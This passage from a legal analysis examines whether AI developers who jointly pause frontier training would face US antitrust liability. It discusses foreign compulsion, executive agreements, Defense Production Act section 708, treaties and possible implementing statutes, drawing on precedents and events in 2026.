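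Exceptions in the order would create a different problem. Suppose D could continue training if it obtained a permit for medical research. If D never applied, the subscribers would argue that it chose to stop that work. If D applied and the ministry refused, the refusal would be strong evidence of compulsion, at least for the medical project. The result also depends on who controls the exception. An exception that D could use whenever it liked would defeat compulsion for any work it covered, because D would be free to continue that work. A permit that the ministry rarely granted would weaken D's claim of compulsion much less.

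If China stopped D's commercial training but made an exception for state projects that let D continue the same work for the military, the commercial halt could still count as compelled. But A and B would have less reason to trust the pause, and the State Department would have less reason to ask a US court to dismiss the claims against D.

On the original facts, with no American authorisation, a private suit by the subscribers would probably go as follows:

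| Participant | Strongest defence | Main weakness | Likely result | Does settled law support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | The pause is lawful under the rule of reason | It resembles an output limit, and courts may not count safety as a benefit to competition | Both stay in the case, and each owes the whole judgment if they lose | Yes on foreign orders, joint liability and contribution; no on whether the pause is lawful |
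| C | The same as A and B | EU authorities can restrict sales but probably not training, and C was free to refuse | C stays in the case | Mostly; *Hartford Fire* covers mere encouragement, but nobody has tested the AI Act's reach over training |
| D | Comity, plus compulsion if the order required it to sign | It made promises to American rivals, and the order may not cover all of them | A fair chance of dismissal in the Second Circuit, and a good one with the State Department's support; less certain elsewhere | No; the Supreme Court has not settled either defence, and the appeals courts differ on comity |
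| E | Compulsion, if it can prove a specific threat | It has no published order or stated penalty | Compulsion and comity probably fail, though the subscribers may be unable to collect | Partly; mere encouragement is not enough, but courts have not settled what proves a private threat |

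## Could the US executive branch protect the firms under existing law?

A and B have no foreign order to plead, so they would look to their own government for protection. Suppose the President supports the example pause and wants the American developers to join without fear of being sued. The President directs federal prosecutors and speaks for the country abroad. But Congress gave injured buyers their own right to sue for treble damages, and the President can't cancel that right by announcing support for the pause.

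### What the Justice Department can promise

The Justice Department can decide not to bring a case, but that decision binds nobody outside the federal government and may not last. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges, so if the pause ended in June 2027, a later administration could prosecute until the middle of 2032, more than three years after the current presidential term ends. A company that had relied on an official assurance would have a good argument that prosecuting it was unfair. The President could also pardon any federal crime, but a pardon would not cancel any damages owed to subscribers.

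A business review letter is a more formal version of the same promise. Companies describe a plan to the Antitrust Division before they carry it out, and the Division tells them whether it currently intends to sue. It can change its mind later, though it says it has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything when requesting a letter. The process can be quick. In spring 2020, the Division promised answers within a week for projects to fight Covid-19, and in early April it cleared five medical distributors to work together, under federal supervision, on getting protective equipment to hospitals.

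Those distributors wanted to increase supply, so the letter was easy to write. A pause holds back better models, and the Division would have to explain why it would not challenge something so close to an output limit. Asking is also risky, because the Division normally publishes the request and its answer. If it refused, the subscribers would have A's own description of the agreement and an official opinion against it. If it agreed, A could show the letter to the judge, who might find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

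In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court considered whether informal official support could protect oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling. The companies said federal officials had known of the buying programme and encouraged it. A 1933 statute had allowed the President to approve industry codes and exempt them from antitrust law, but the companies had never obtained that approval. The Court held that officials' knowledge or even tacit approval of the programme could not give the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. For A and B, this is probably the most important precedent on executive support. A phone call from the White House or a speech in favour of the pause would not protect them.

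The government can also give its views in a private lawsuit. Federal law lets the Attorney General send a lawyer to any state or federal court to represent the interests of the United States, usually by filing a "statement of interest". The government could use one to tell the judge that the suit harms relations with China. That would help D's comity argument, but A and B have no comity argument.

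A statement about antitrust law itself would help the firms more. The Department could argue that the court should judge the pause under the rule of reason and count safety as a benefit to competition. Judges consider the Department's views on such questions but aren't bound by them, and *Professional Engineers* is a precedent against the second argument.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

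The best protection under existing law is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The section lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" at the government's initiative, and gives them a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases over what they do under that agreement. The defence also covers similar state laws, so it would work against the subscribers and state attorneys general as well as federal prosecutors.

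The procedure is demanding:

1. The President finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to programmes that prepare for it.
2. The official in charge consults the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and gets the Attorney General's approval before starting talks with the companies.
3. A government official chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. The public normally gets notice of them, and the government keeps a record.
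4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for the national defence, and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General publishes a finding that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose.

The agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. To use the defence, a company must prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct was within the agreement's scope. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement. A plaintiff can still defeat the defence by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

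The example pause would fail these conditions because the five developers made the agreement themselves. Approval now would not cover what they have already done. They would need to start again, with the government calling the meetings.

It is less clear whether any training limit could qualify. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An administration could find that unrestrained training exposes power grids and banks to cyberattacks, and that a six-month limit would give defenders time to prepare. The main provision does not expressly require an agreement to increase production.

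But section 708's heading refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and the government has used the power mostly to increase supply. Shipping companies have agreed to provide vessels for military transport, and in August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. A judge might be unwilling to read a statute about mobilising industry as permission to slow it down. The subscribers would also challenge the Attorney General's finding, and could point to outside evaluators, separate audits or security rules as ways to reduce the danger without stopping every developer's training runs.

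The textual argument is respectable, and a published finding by the Attorney General would strengthen it. But this would be a new use of the statute, and A and B would risk liability for the entire judgment by relying on it.

Foreign participants complicate the plan further. The defence is available to "any person", so the statute doesn't plainly exclude a Chinese company. But an administration would find it awkward to include Chinese rivals in an agreement it justified as national defence. It could approve an agreement between A and B alone and leave China to order D separately. A and B would then have to avoid promising D anything beyond the approved terms, because the defence covers only conduct within the agreement.

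The President could instead try to order A and B to stop. If each company separately obeyed a valid order, there would be no agreement to challenge under antitrust law, as in the rent ordinance case. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages for complying with orders made under it. But the President would need legal authority to give the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. The Defense Production Act has allowed presidents to direct scarce materials and facilities to defence needs, a power Congress has to renew periodically. Using that power to forbid training, when nobody wants the computing for defence work, would require a very broad reading of the Act.

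### Steel: the executive arranges a limit

American governments have often wanted foreign competitors to sell less in the United States. In 1968 cheap imported steel was hurting American producers, and Congress was considering quotas. The State Department preferred to get promises from foreign producers, and Japanese and European steelmakers wrote to the Secretary of State that they would limit their exports. Each group would send no more than about 5.75 million tons in 1969, with modest growth afterwards. In 1972 they extended the limits to 1974, and British producers joined.

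Groups of competitors had agreed, at the request of American diplomats, on how much they would sell to Americans, which was very risky under antitrust law.

Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, sued the Secretary of State and the steelmakers in 1972. It dropped its Sherman Act claims before the trial judge ruled, so the remaining question was whether the executive could arrange such limits without following the trade statutes' procedures. Judge Gesell held in 1973 that it could, but he also declared that the executive had no power to exempt the arrangements from antitrust law.

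On appeal, in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that the President could ask for voluntary promises. By two votes to one, it treated the steelmakers' letters as statements of intention with no legal force, so the trade statutes did not prohibit them. Nobody was still pressing an antitrust claim, so the court set aside Gesell's declaration about antitrust and never decided whether the steelmakers had broken the Sherman Act.

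In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress protected everyone who had negotiated or carried out the steel limits from liability under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The protection applied only to arrangements made at the Secretary of State's request before the Act became law, and only if they ended by 1 January 1975. President Ford signed the Act on 3 January 1975, so the protection covered only arrangements that had already ended. It gave the executive no power to protect firms that joined later ones.

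The steelmakers came out unharmed, and nobody proved they needed the statute, as a supporter of executive power could point out. But they and their lawyers had spent two years in court over promises the State Department had asked for, and it took an Act of Congress to remove the risk. A and B would be in a worse position, since they are American companies limiting what they develop at home, with no tradition of trade diplomacy to support them.

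### Cars: an order instead of a promise

By 1981, when the Reagan administration wanted Japan to export fewer cars to the United States, American officials had learned from the steel case. Both governments knew that an agreement among Toyota, Nissan and the other Japanese carmakers could be a Section 1 conspiracy, so the Japanese government set the limit itself. On 1 May its trade ministry announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the first year. It would divide the total among the companies, require reports from them, and impose export licensing if they exceeded their shares.

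A few days later, Attorney General William French Smith wrote to Japan's ambassador that, in his view, American law would properly treat the companies' compliance as compelled by their government, and American courts would probably agree. The letter did not bind any court, and apparently no court ever had to rule on it.

The letter depended on the Japanese government making the decisions that would otherwise have looked like a cartel's. The ministry set the total and each company's share, so the carmakers had little left to agree on. The US could write a similar letter about D if China set the computing threshold itself and ordered D to comply. China would have more reason to publish a proper order if it knew the US would treat the order as compulsion.

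This would still not protect A and B. General Motors and Ford did not need protection in 1981 because they had not promised anyone that they would make fewer cars. They could each raise prices separately once the Japanese limit took effect. An international limit on AI training, by contrast, would require American developers to limit their training too.

### The government's brief in the television case

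The Reagan administration defended the same view in the Supreme Court in *Matsushita*. Zenith and another American television maker accused Japanese companies of a long conspiracy to drive them out of business by selling cheaply in the United States. Their evidence included agreements that set minimum export prices and limited the number of American distributors each company could use. Japan's trade ministry said in a formal statement that it had directed those agreements.

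The Third Circuit allowed the claims to go to trial anyway. The US government then supported the Japanese companies as a friend of the court. It argued that companies should not be liable for what their government had compelled, and that the Third Circuit should have accepted the ministry's account. The government had its own interest in the outcome because it was relying on Japan to limit car exports, and a ruling that ignored a ministry's statement would have made such arrangements riskier for the companies.

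The Court avoided the question in 1986. Minimum prices and limits on distributors would, if anything, have helped Zenith by limiting how far its rivals could undercut it. Zenith could not recover damages for them, so it did not matter whether Japan had required them. The Court then held that the alleged conspiracy to sell at a loss for two decades made too little economic sense to go to trial on the evidence offered.

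D could cite the brief as proof that the government has supported the compulsion defence when it suited American policy. The brief would be less useful for predicting the government's position, because in the vitamin C litigation the government told the same Court that judges did not have to accept a Chinese ministry's statement as conclusive. An administration that wanted the pause would presumably return to something like the 1985 position, but the next administration could change it again.

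### What an executive agreement could displace

An executive agreement, which the President makes with another country without the Senate's two-thirds vote, creates an international commitment, whereas letters and briefs state the government's opinion. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a training limit in this form, A and B would argue that the agreement overrides the subscribers' claims. Their best authority would be *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981).

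Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, and President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, sued Iran's atomic energy organisation for about $3.4 million it was owed for work on a proposed nuclear plant. The two countries settled the crisis in January 1981, with the United States promising to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. President Reagan then suspended the claims by executive order.

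The Supreme Court upheld the suspension. No statute expressly gave the President this power, but presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign countries for nearly two centuries, and Congress had repeatedly accepted the practice and passed laws to support it. Justice William Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow. The Court considered it important that the settlement was necessary to resolve a major foreign policy dispute and that the claimants had another forum for their claims.

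An agreement on AI training looks quite different from the Iranian settlement. Dames & Moore had a claim against a foreign state, while the subscribers are suing companies, two of them American. The settlement dealt with existing debts, but A and B would want permission for future conduct that Section 1 forbids. The subscribers would also lose their claims altogether unless the governments created a tribunal or a compensation fund.

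A settlement could be closer to *Dames & Moore* if the subscribers had already sued D and E, China had protested, and the two governments agreed to pay the claims from a common fund. Presidents have settled claims against foreign companies as well as foreign states. Even so, the settlement would suit claims against D and E much better than claims against A and B, because a lawsuit between an American subscriber and an American developer is not a dispute with another country. Unless the fund paid for the losses of D's customers, the subscribers could recover those losses from A.

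*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a 1999 California law that required insurers operating in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could trace unpaid claims. The US government had meanwhile negotiated the executive agreement behind *Ungaro-Benages*, under which a German foundation would pay such claims. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because the law interfered with the President's choice to obtain disclosure through negotiation. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the agreement did not address disclosure laws like California's, and that judges should not infer such a conflict from officials' statements.

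A and B could use *Garamendi* against a suit under a state antitrust statute. If the President had agreed with China that American developers would stop for six months, a California court order telling them to resume would interfere directly with that agreement. This argument has some force, but states have long enforced their own antitrust laws, and *Garamendi* suggests that a clearer conflict is needed when a state acts in a field it has traditionally regulated. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also described these precedents narrowly, as cases about settling civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals.

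Even a complete victory on this point would leave the Section 1 claims in place. A federal statute normally overrides an executive agreement that conflicts with it. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce an agreement under which Canada limited its potato exports to protect American farmers, partly because the President had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for restricting imports. The Supreme Court later upheld the result on another ground, so the precedent is weaker. But the Fourth Circuit's reasoning fits a training limit well, since Congress has already set out how competitors can get antitrust protection for national defence.

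A and B might do better in the Ninth Circuit, where *D'Augusta* would protect the deal between the governments but not any promises the developers made to each other about carrying it out.

### The waiver nobody could simply grant

The industry began asking for protection in September 2026. In his essay calling for slower progress, Amodei said that government mediation would help and that competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

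This is almost the reverse of section 708, under which the government has to start the talks, chair them and supervise what follows. No federal agency has a general power to waive Section 1 for companies that want to talk to each other. The agencies could promise not to challenge the talks, but a waiver that blocked private suits would need a new or existing act of Congress. C has nobody to ask for a waiver either. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only later safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

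Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. That is reasonable if the companies are only comparing safety tests, which seldom restrains anyone's output. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins takes a similar view of safety work in general, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the waiver debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

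But the two statements look bad together. According to The Next Web, the class action filed that week treats Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway. A judge should be careful with this argument, because cautious companies ask whether something is lawful, and Altman could have meant talks that need no exemption.

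Officials had been fairly open-minded earlier in the year. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was willing to consider "creative solutions" but said the division was watching AI companies for unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The tone changed once companies asked for an exemption. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for new regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

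The companies later seem to have asked for more than Amodei had. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors, so the criticism is that the leading developers want the government's help to stay ahead.

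Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao share the administration's suspicion, dismissing the request as "a ruse" in the *Washington Monthly*. Their article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The suspicion is well founded in one respect, because the companies that would write the terms of a slowdown are already ahead, and a rule that froze everyone's progress would keep others from catching up. That doesn't show the safety concerns are false, but it gives Congress a reason to have outsiders set the threshold and decide when the limit ends.

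A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow AI needed special protection. Most preferred guidance, and hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that ordinary antitrust analysis could handle such an agreement, with help from business review letters or similar opinions from the Federal Trade Commission. One contributor recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that agencies might start excusing lost competition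 whenever they liked the social goal, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024, and took comments until 24 April. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, had voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The agencies had apparently not published a replacement by mid-November, when the Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance.

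New guidelines might not help a pause much. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote one of the more sympathetic comments. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asked the agencies to create safe harbours for AI research, shared infrastructure, and standards and safety testing. But Abbott would exclude "naked" agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider joint project, and a flat promise not to train looks very much like such an agreement.

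Congress made a similar distinction in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research and production ventures but excludes agreements that restrict output. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that have notified the agencies risk only actual damages. In the earlier example, that would cut the judgment from $360 million to $120 million. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, for a fixed time and subject to review. Without such an amendment, A and B could use the Act for a joint safety laboratory but probably not for the pause.

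### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the class action began, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document asks developers of frontier models to control risks during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

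The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which does not amount to a mandate for a training limit.

Published accounts of the Accord mention neither antitrust protection nor the finding and certification that section 708 requires, and a President's signature could not create such protection. Most of what the companies promised hardly needs it, because each can hire an auditor and monitor its own models without restraining anyone else, and competitors often write technical standards together lawfully.

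The regular meetings are riskier. If the companies used one to agree on how fast to release new models, the Accord would not excuse them, and *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that the presence of White House staff would not either. Plaintiffs could also use the meetings to show that the companies had a chance to agree, although a meeting alone would prove very little. A careful company would send an antitrust lawyer, keep to a written agenda, and leave if anyone raised the timing of training runs.

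By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the Accord as support for outside evaluation and proposed a federal law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit written by Congress would address the antitrust problem far better than a waiver, because each developer would be obeying the law and would not need a promise from its rivals.

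## Would a treaty take the pause outside antitrust law?

A treaty could take the pause outside antitrust law, but probably not by itself. Treaties mainly bind governments, and the subscribers are suing companies. A and B are safe only when a rule of American law requires each of them to stop, and Congress would normally have to enact that rule. The developers would then not need to promise each other anything, because their governments would have exchanged the promises.

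### Obeying a law is not conspiring

Suppose Congress forbids anyone in the United States, for six months, to start a training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing. A and B each stop because the law requires it. Their conduct looks the same from outside as in the example pause, but Section 1 requires an agreement, and in the rent ordinance case the Supreme Court found no agreement where landlords had obeyed the same rule. The subscribers also could not infer an agreement from A and B stopping at the same time, because the statute explains the timing.

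A statute would also settle whether safety can justify less competition. The engineers in *Professional Engineers* lost because they wanted a court to decide that competition was dangerous in their profession. Congress can decide that for any industry, and competitors may lawfully ask it to.

The protection covers only what the law requires. In *National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross* (1981), a health insurer in Kansas City refused to give a new hospital its usual contract because a local planning body had not found that the area needed the hospital. The insurer argued that it was carrying out the policy of Congress, which had created the planning system. The Supreme Court let the hospital sue, largely because no regulator had ordered the insurer to refuse. A and B would be in the insurer's position if Congress merely urged developers to coordinate their pace and let them set the terms.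 They would also have no protection if they agreed on prices for their existing models during a six-month ban.

### Treaties that judges cannot apply

The Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but American courts directly apply only self-executing treaties, which take effect without a further act of Congress. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty required Texas police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican later sentenced to death, that he could ask his consulate for help, but they never did. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans.

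Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The Supreme Court interpreted this as a promise by governments to act later, so the ruling did not bind Texas unless Congress passed a law. The Court also held that President Bush could not make the ruling binding by instructing the state courts to comply, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

A treaty clause requiring each government to prohibit large training runs would almost certainly be the same kind of promise. The United States would be obligated to China to ban these runs, but A and B would be free to continue them until Congress acted. If they agreed to stop before then, the treaty would not excuse their agreement under antitrust law.

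A treaty can do more. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set rules for airlines' liability to passengers. In *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a passenger who had no claim under the convention could not sue under New York law instead. An AI treaty could similarly include two rules that a judge could apply directly: no developer may start a training run above the threshold, and nobody may recover damages from a developer for complying.

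A treaty could take the pause outside antitrust law without a statute, but this is unlikely. When the Senate consents to a treaty, it often declares that the treaty is not self-executing, which means that US courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. On the usual view, a treaty also cannot create a crime by itself, so a ban without a statute would have weak penalties.

If a self-executing treaty and a federal statute conflict, the later one prevails, as the Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). Usually that has meant a new statute overriding an old treaty, but in *Cook v. United States* (1933) the Court applied a 1924 treaty with Britain over a 1922 statute. During Prohibition, the Coast Guard had boarded a British boat, the *Mazel Tov*, about eleven and a half miles off Massachusetts. The statute allowed boarding up to twelve miles out, but the treaty allowed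 it only within an hour's sailing of the coast, and the boat was too slow to cover the distance in that time.

A treaty made in 2027 would be later than the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890. The later date gives A and B only limited help, because judges first try to interpret the two texts so that both can stand. A treaty that only requires governments to limit training does not conflict with Section 1, since a government can keep that promise by regulating its own developers. A self-executing treaty that required the developers to make an agreement with each other would conflict with Section 1, but governments would have little reason to write one that way.

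Congress could also pass a later statute that allowed training to resume. American judges would apply that statute even if it put the United States in breach of its promise to China.

### When a new law does not mention antitrust

If Congress passed an AI statute that didn't mention antitrust, A and B could argue that it had implicitly displaced the Sherman Act, but courts are reluctant to accept that argument. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a bank merger violated antitrust law even though a federal regulator had approved it after considering its effect on competition.

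*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) is the best modern precedent for A and B. Investors accused ten investment banks of agreeing to make people who wanted shares in new companies promise to buy more later at higher prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because securities law was clearly incompatible with them. It considered four things:

1. Whether a regulator had power to supervise the conduct.
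2. Whether the regulator used that power.
3. Whether applying both bodies of law would risk conflicting instructions.
4. Whether the conduct was central to what the regulator supervised.

Decades of detailed securities regulation gave the banks a good case on all four. A treaty with no American regulator behind it would fail on the first two. A new agency that set the training threshold and inspected data centres would bring A and B much closer to the banks' position, but they would probably still have to litigate for years to find out whether antitrust law applied to the pause.

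Congress can also rule out this argument. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 says that it does not change how antitrust law applies, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this clause barred it from finding implied immunity. Congress could easily add a similar clause to an AI bill, because it would reassure legislators who distrust the companies.

### Production allowances under the Montreal Protocol

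The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and foam. Industrial countries had to hold production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% and later 50% of those levels. If DuPont and the other American producers had agreed among themselves to make those cuts, they would have formed a textbook cartel.

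In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned each producer of ozone-depleting chemicals allowances based on what it had made in 1986. Congress wrote the allowance system into the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which also required a full phase-out. A company that had made 100 tons received allowances for 100 tons, then for fewer, and could not lawfully produce without them. Each producer dealt with the agency and had no reason to ask its rivals what they planned. The agency also limited consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so imports could not simply replace what domestic producers stopped making.

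The example pause would be even easier to convert into a mandate. Its threshold is the same for everyone, so an agency would not have to divide anything among companies. Congress would forbid runs above the threshold, A and B would each obey, and China would give D and E the same order.

Allowances would suit a longer limit on total computing. Suppose developer A used 50 units of computing for training last year, developer B used 30 and smaller companies together used 20. The agency keeps the total at 100 but gives each company allowances for 80% of what it used, so A gets 40, B gets 24 and the smaller companies get 16. The agency holds the remaining 20 for newcomers.

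If B then wanted to sell A some of its allowance, the two rivals would have to make a contract about how much each could train. The 1990 statute let CFC producers trade allowances under the EPA's rules. An AI statute could do the same, but the agency should approve each sale, because otherwise A could buy up allowances just to keep others from training.

### Oil companies with permission to talk

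Some international commitments work only if competitors cooperate. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, the United States and other importing countries set up the International Energy Program, under which they promised to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. But oil companies owned most of the tankers and knew where the cargoes were, so to share the oil, the companies would have to tell one another about their supplies and decide together who delivered what.

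Congress dealt with this in section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which lets oil companies develop voluntary agreements to carry out the programme and gives them a defence to suits under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. The conditions, including official supervision and the Attorney General's approval, closely resemble those of section 708 of the Defense Production Act, as does what a company must prove to use the defence. Participants must keep full records of their meetings and other communications, with a verbatim transcript where practicable.

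Unlike section 708, this provision exists to carry out a particular international commitment, so nobody has to read a statute about defence production broadly to cover that commitment. It also gives companies a defence to some contract claims, which A would want if it had promised a business customer a new model by a certain date or had reserved cloud computing capacity it could no longer use.

Section 252 would be a poor way to set the threshold for a training limit but a good model for verification. Engineers from A, B and D might have to agree on how to count computing, seal idle chips, or warn each other about a dangerous model, and a simple ban cannot settle those details. Congress could combine the two approaches by imposing the limit itself and giving developers a defence only for the technical talks.

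### What Congress would have to settle

An implementing statute would need to deal with at least six matters:

1. **The limit.** Congress or an agency should define the threshold, the dates and the exceptions, and leave the developers no terms to negotiate. It should also decide what happens if treaty members later change the threshold. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. An agency would need power from Congress to adopt such a change.
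2. **Verification data.** Start dates, chip counts and test results would help rivals predict each other's next products. Developers should send them to an inspectorate, which could report compliance without revealing the details. Under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors already visit American chemical plants, and the law protects the companies' confidential information.
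3. **Private suits.** If developers may cooperate, the statute should expressly bar damages and injunctions for conduct within the approved plan. It should also settle whether that affects cases already in court, such as *Buist*.
4. **State law.** Silence would be risky, because the Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that states may give buyers antitrust remedies that federal law does not. Congress can override state antitrust law for the pause and leave other state AI laws alone.
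5. **Foreign firms.** A ban on training in the United States would not affect D's data centres in China. Congress could also forbid the sale in America of models that someone had trained abroad above the threshold, much as the consumption limit covered imported CFCs. Any defence for technical talks should name foreign participants, including D.
6. **Expiry.** The limit should end on a fixed date unless Congress or the agency renews it. The defence has to last longer, because private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue. If A and B kept holding back after the ban ended, a court could treat that as evidence of a new agreement.

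### Europe and China keep their own competition laws

An American statute would not bind the European Commission or China's market regulator, and both could investigate the same pause. European law has its own compulsion rule. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative, so they do not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition.

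The same court added a limit in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003). Italian law had required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production quotas among them. The court held that a competition authority must refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with EU competition law. The authority cannot punish companies for past conduct the law required, but it can punish them if they continue after its decision not to apply the law takes effect. An order to C from its home government would therefore protect C less securely than an EU regulation that limited training directly.

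The court developed this rule for the laws of EU countries, so it is less clear how far an American or Chinese order would count. *Wood Pulp* suggests that the form of the American statute would matter. The American exporters relied on a US law that exempted export associations from antitrust law. The European court saw no conflict, because the law allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it. A could expect the same answer in Brussels if it relied on a defence modelled on section 252, but it would have a better argument if Congress had ordered it to stop.

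China could avoid the problem for D by publishing an order or applying the public-interest exception in its own competition law. Ideally, the treaty would oblige every member to protect developers that comply.

### Draft treaties and the talks with China

The most detailed published draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, well below most estimates of what was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Members would also register large groups of AI chips and restrict some research.

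The draft appears to have no antitrust clause. It hardly needs one for the ban itself, which each government would impose on its own developers. Governments' promises to prohibit training are unlikely to be self-executing, though, so Congress would have to pass a statute, which could also cover any talks between companies. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would have national regulators license large models and bar the most powerful ones for 20 years. A developer that held off training because it was refused a licence would also be obeying a government order.

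Governments have agreed to far less than these drafts propose. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident the channel covered or what notices it required. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

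The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announcements committed the governments only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". A judge could not read those words as an order to D or as permission for A and B.

Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

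Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a limit on training. If the guardrails ever include one, a published text would help D far more than an official's summary, for the same reasons written orders helped in the earlier cases.

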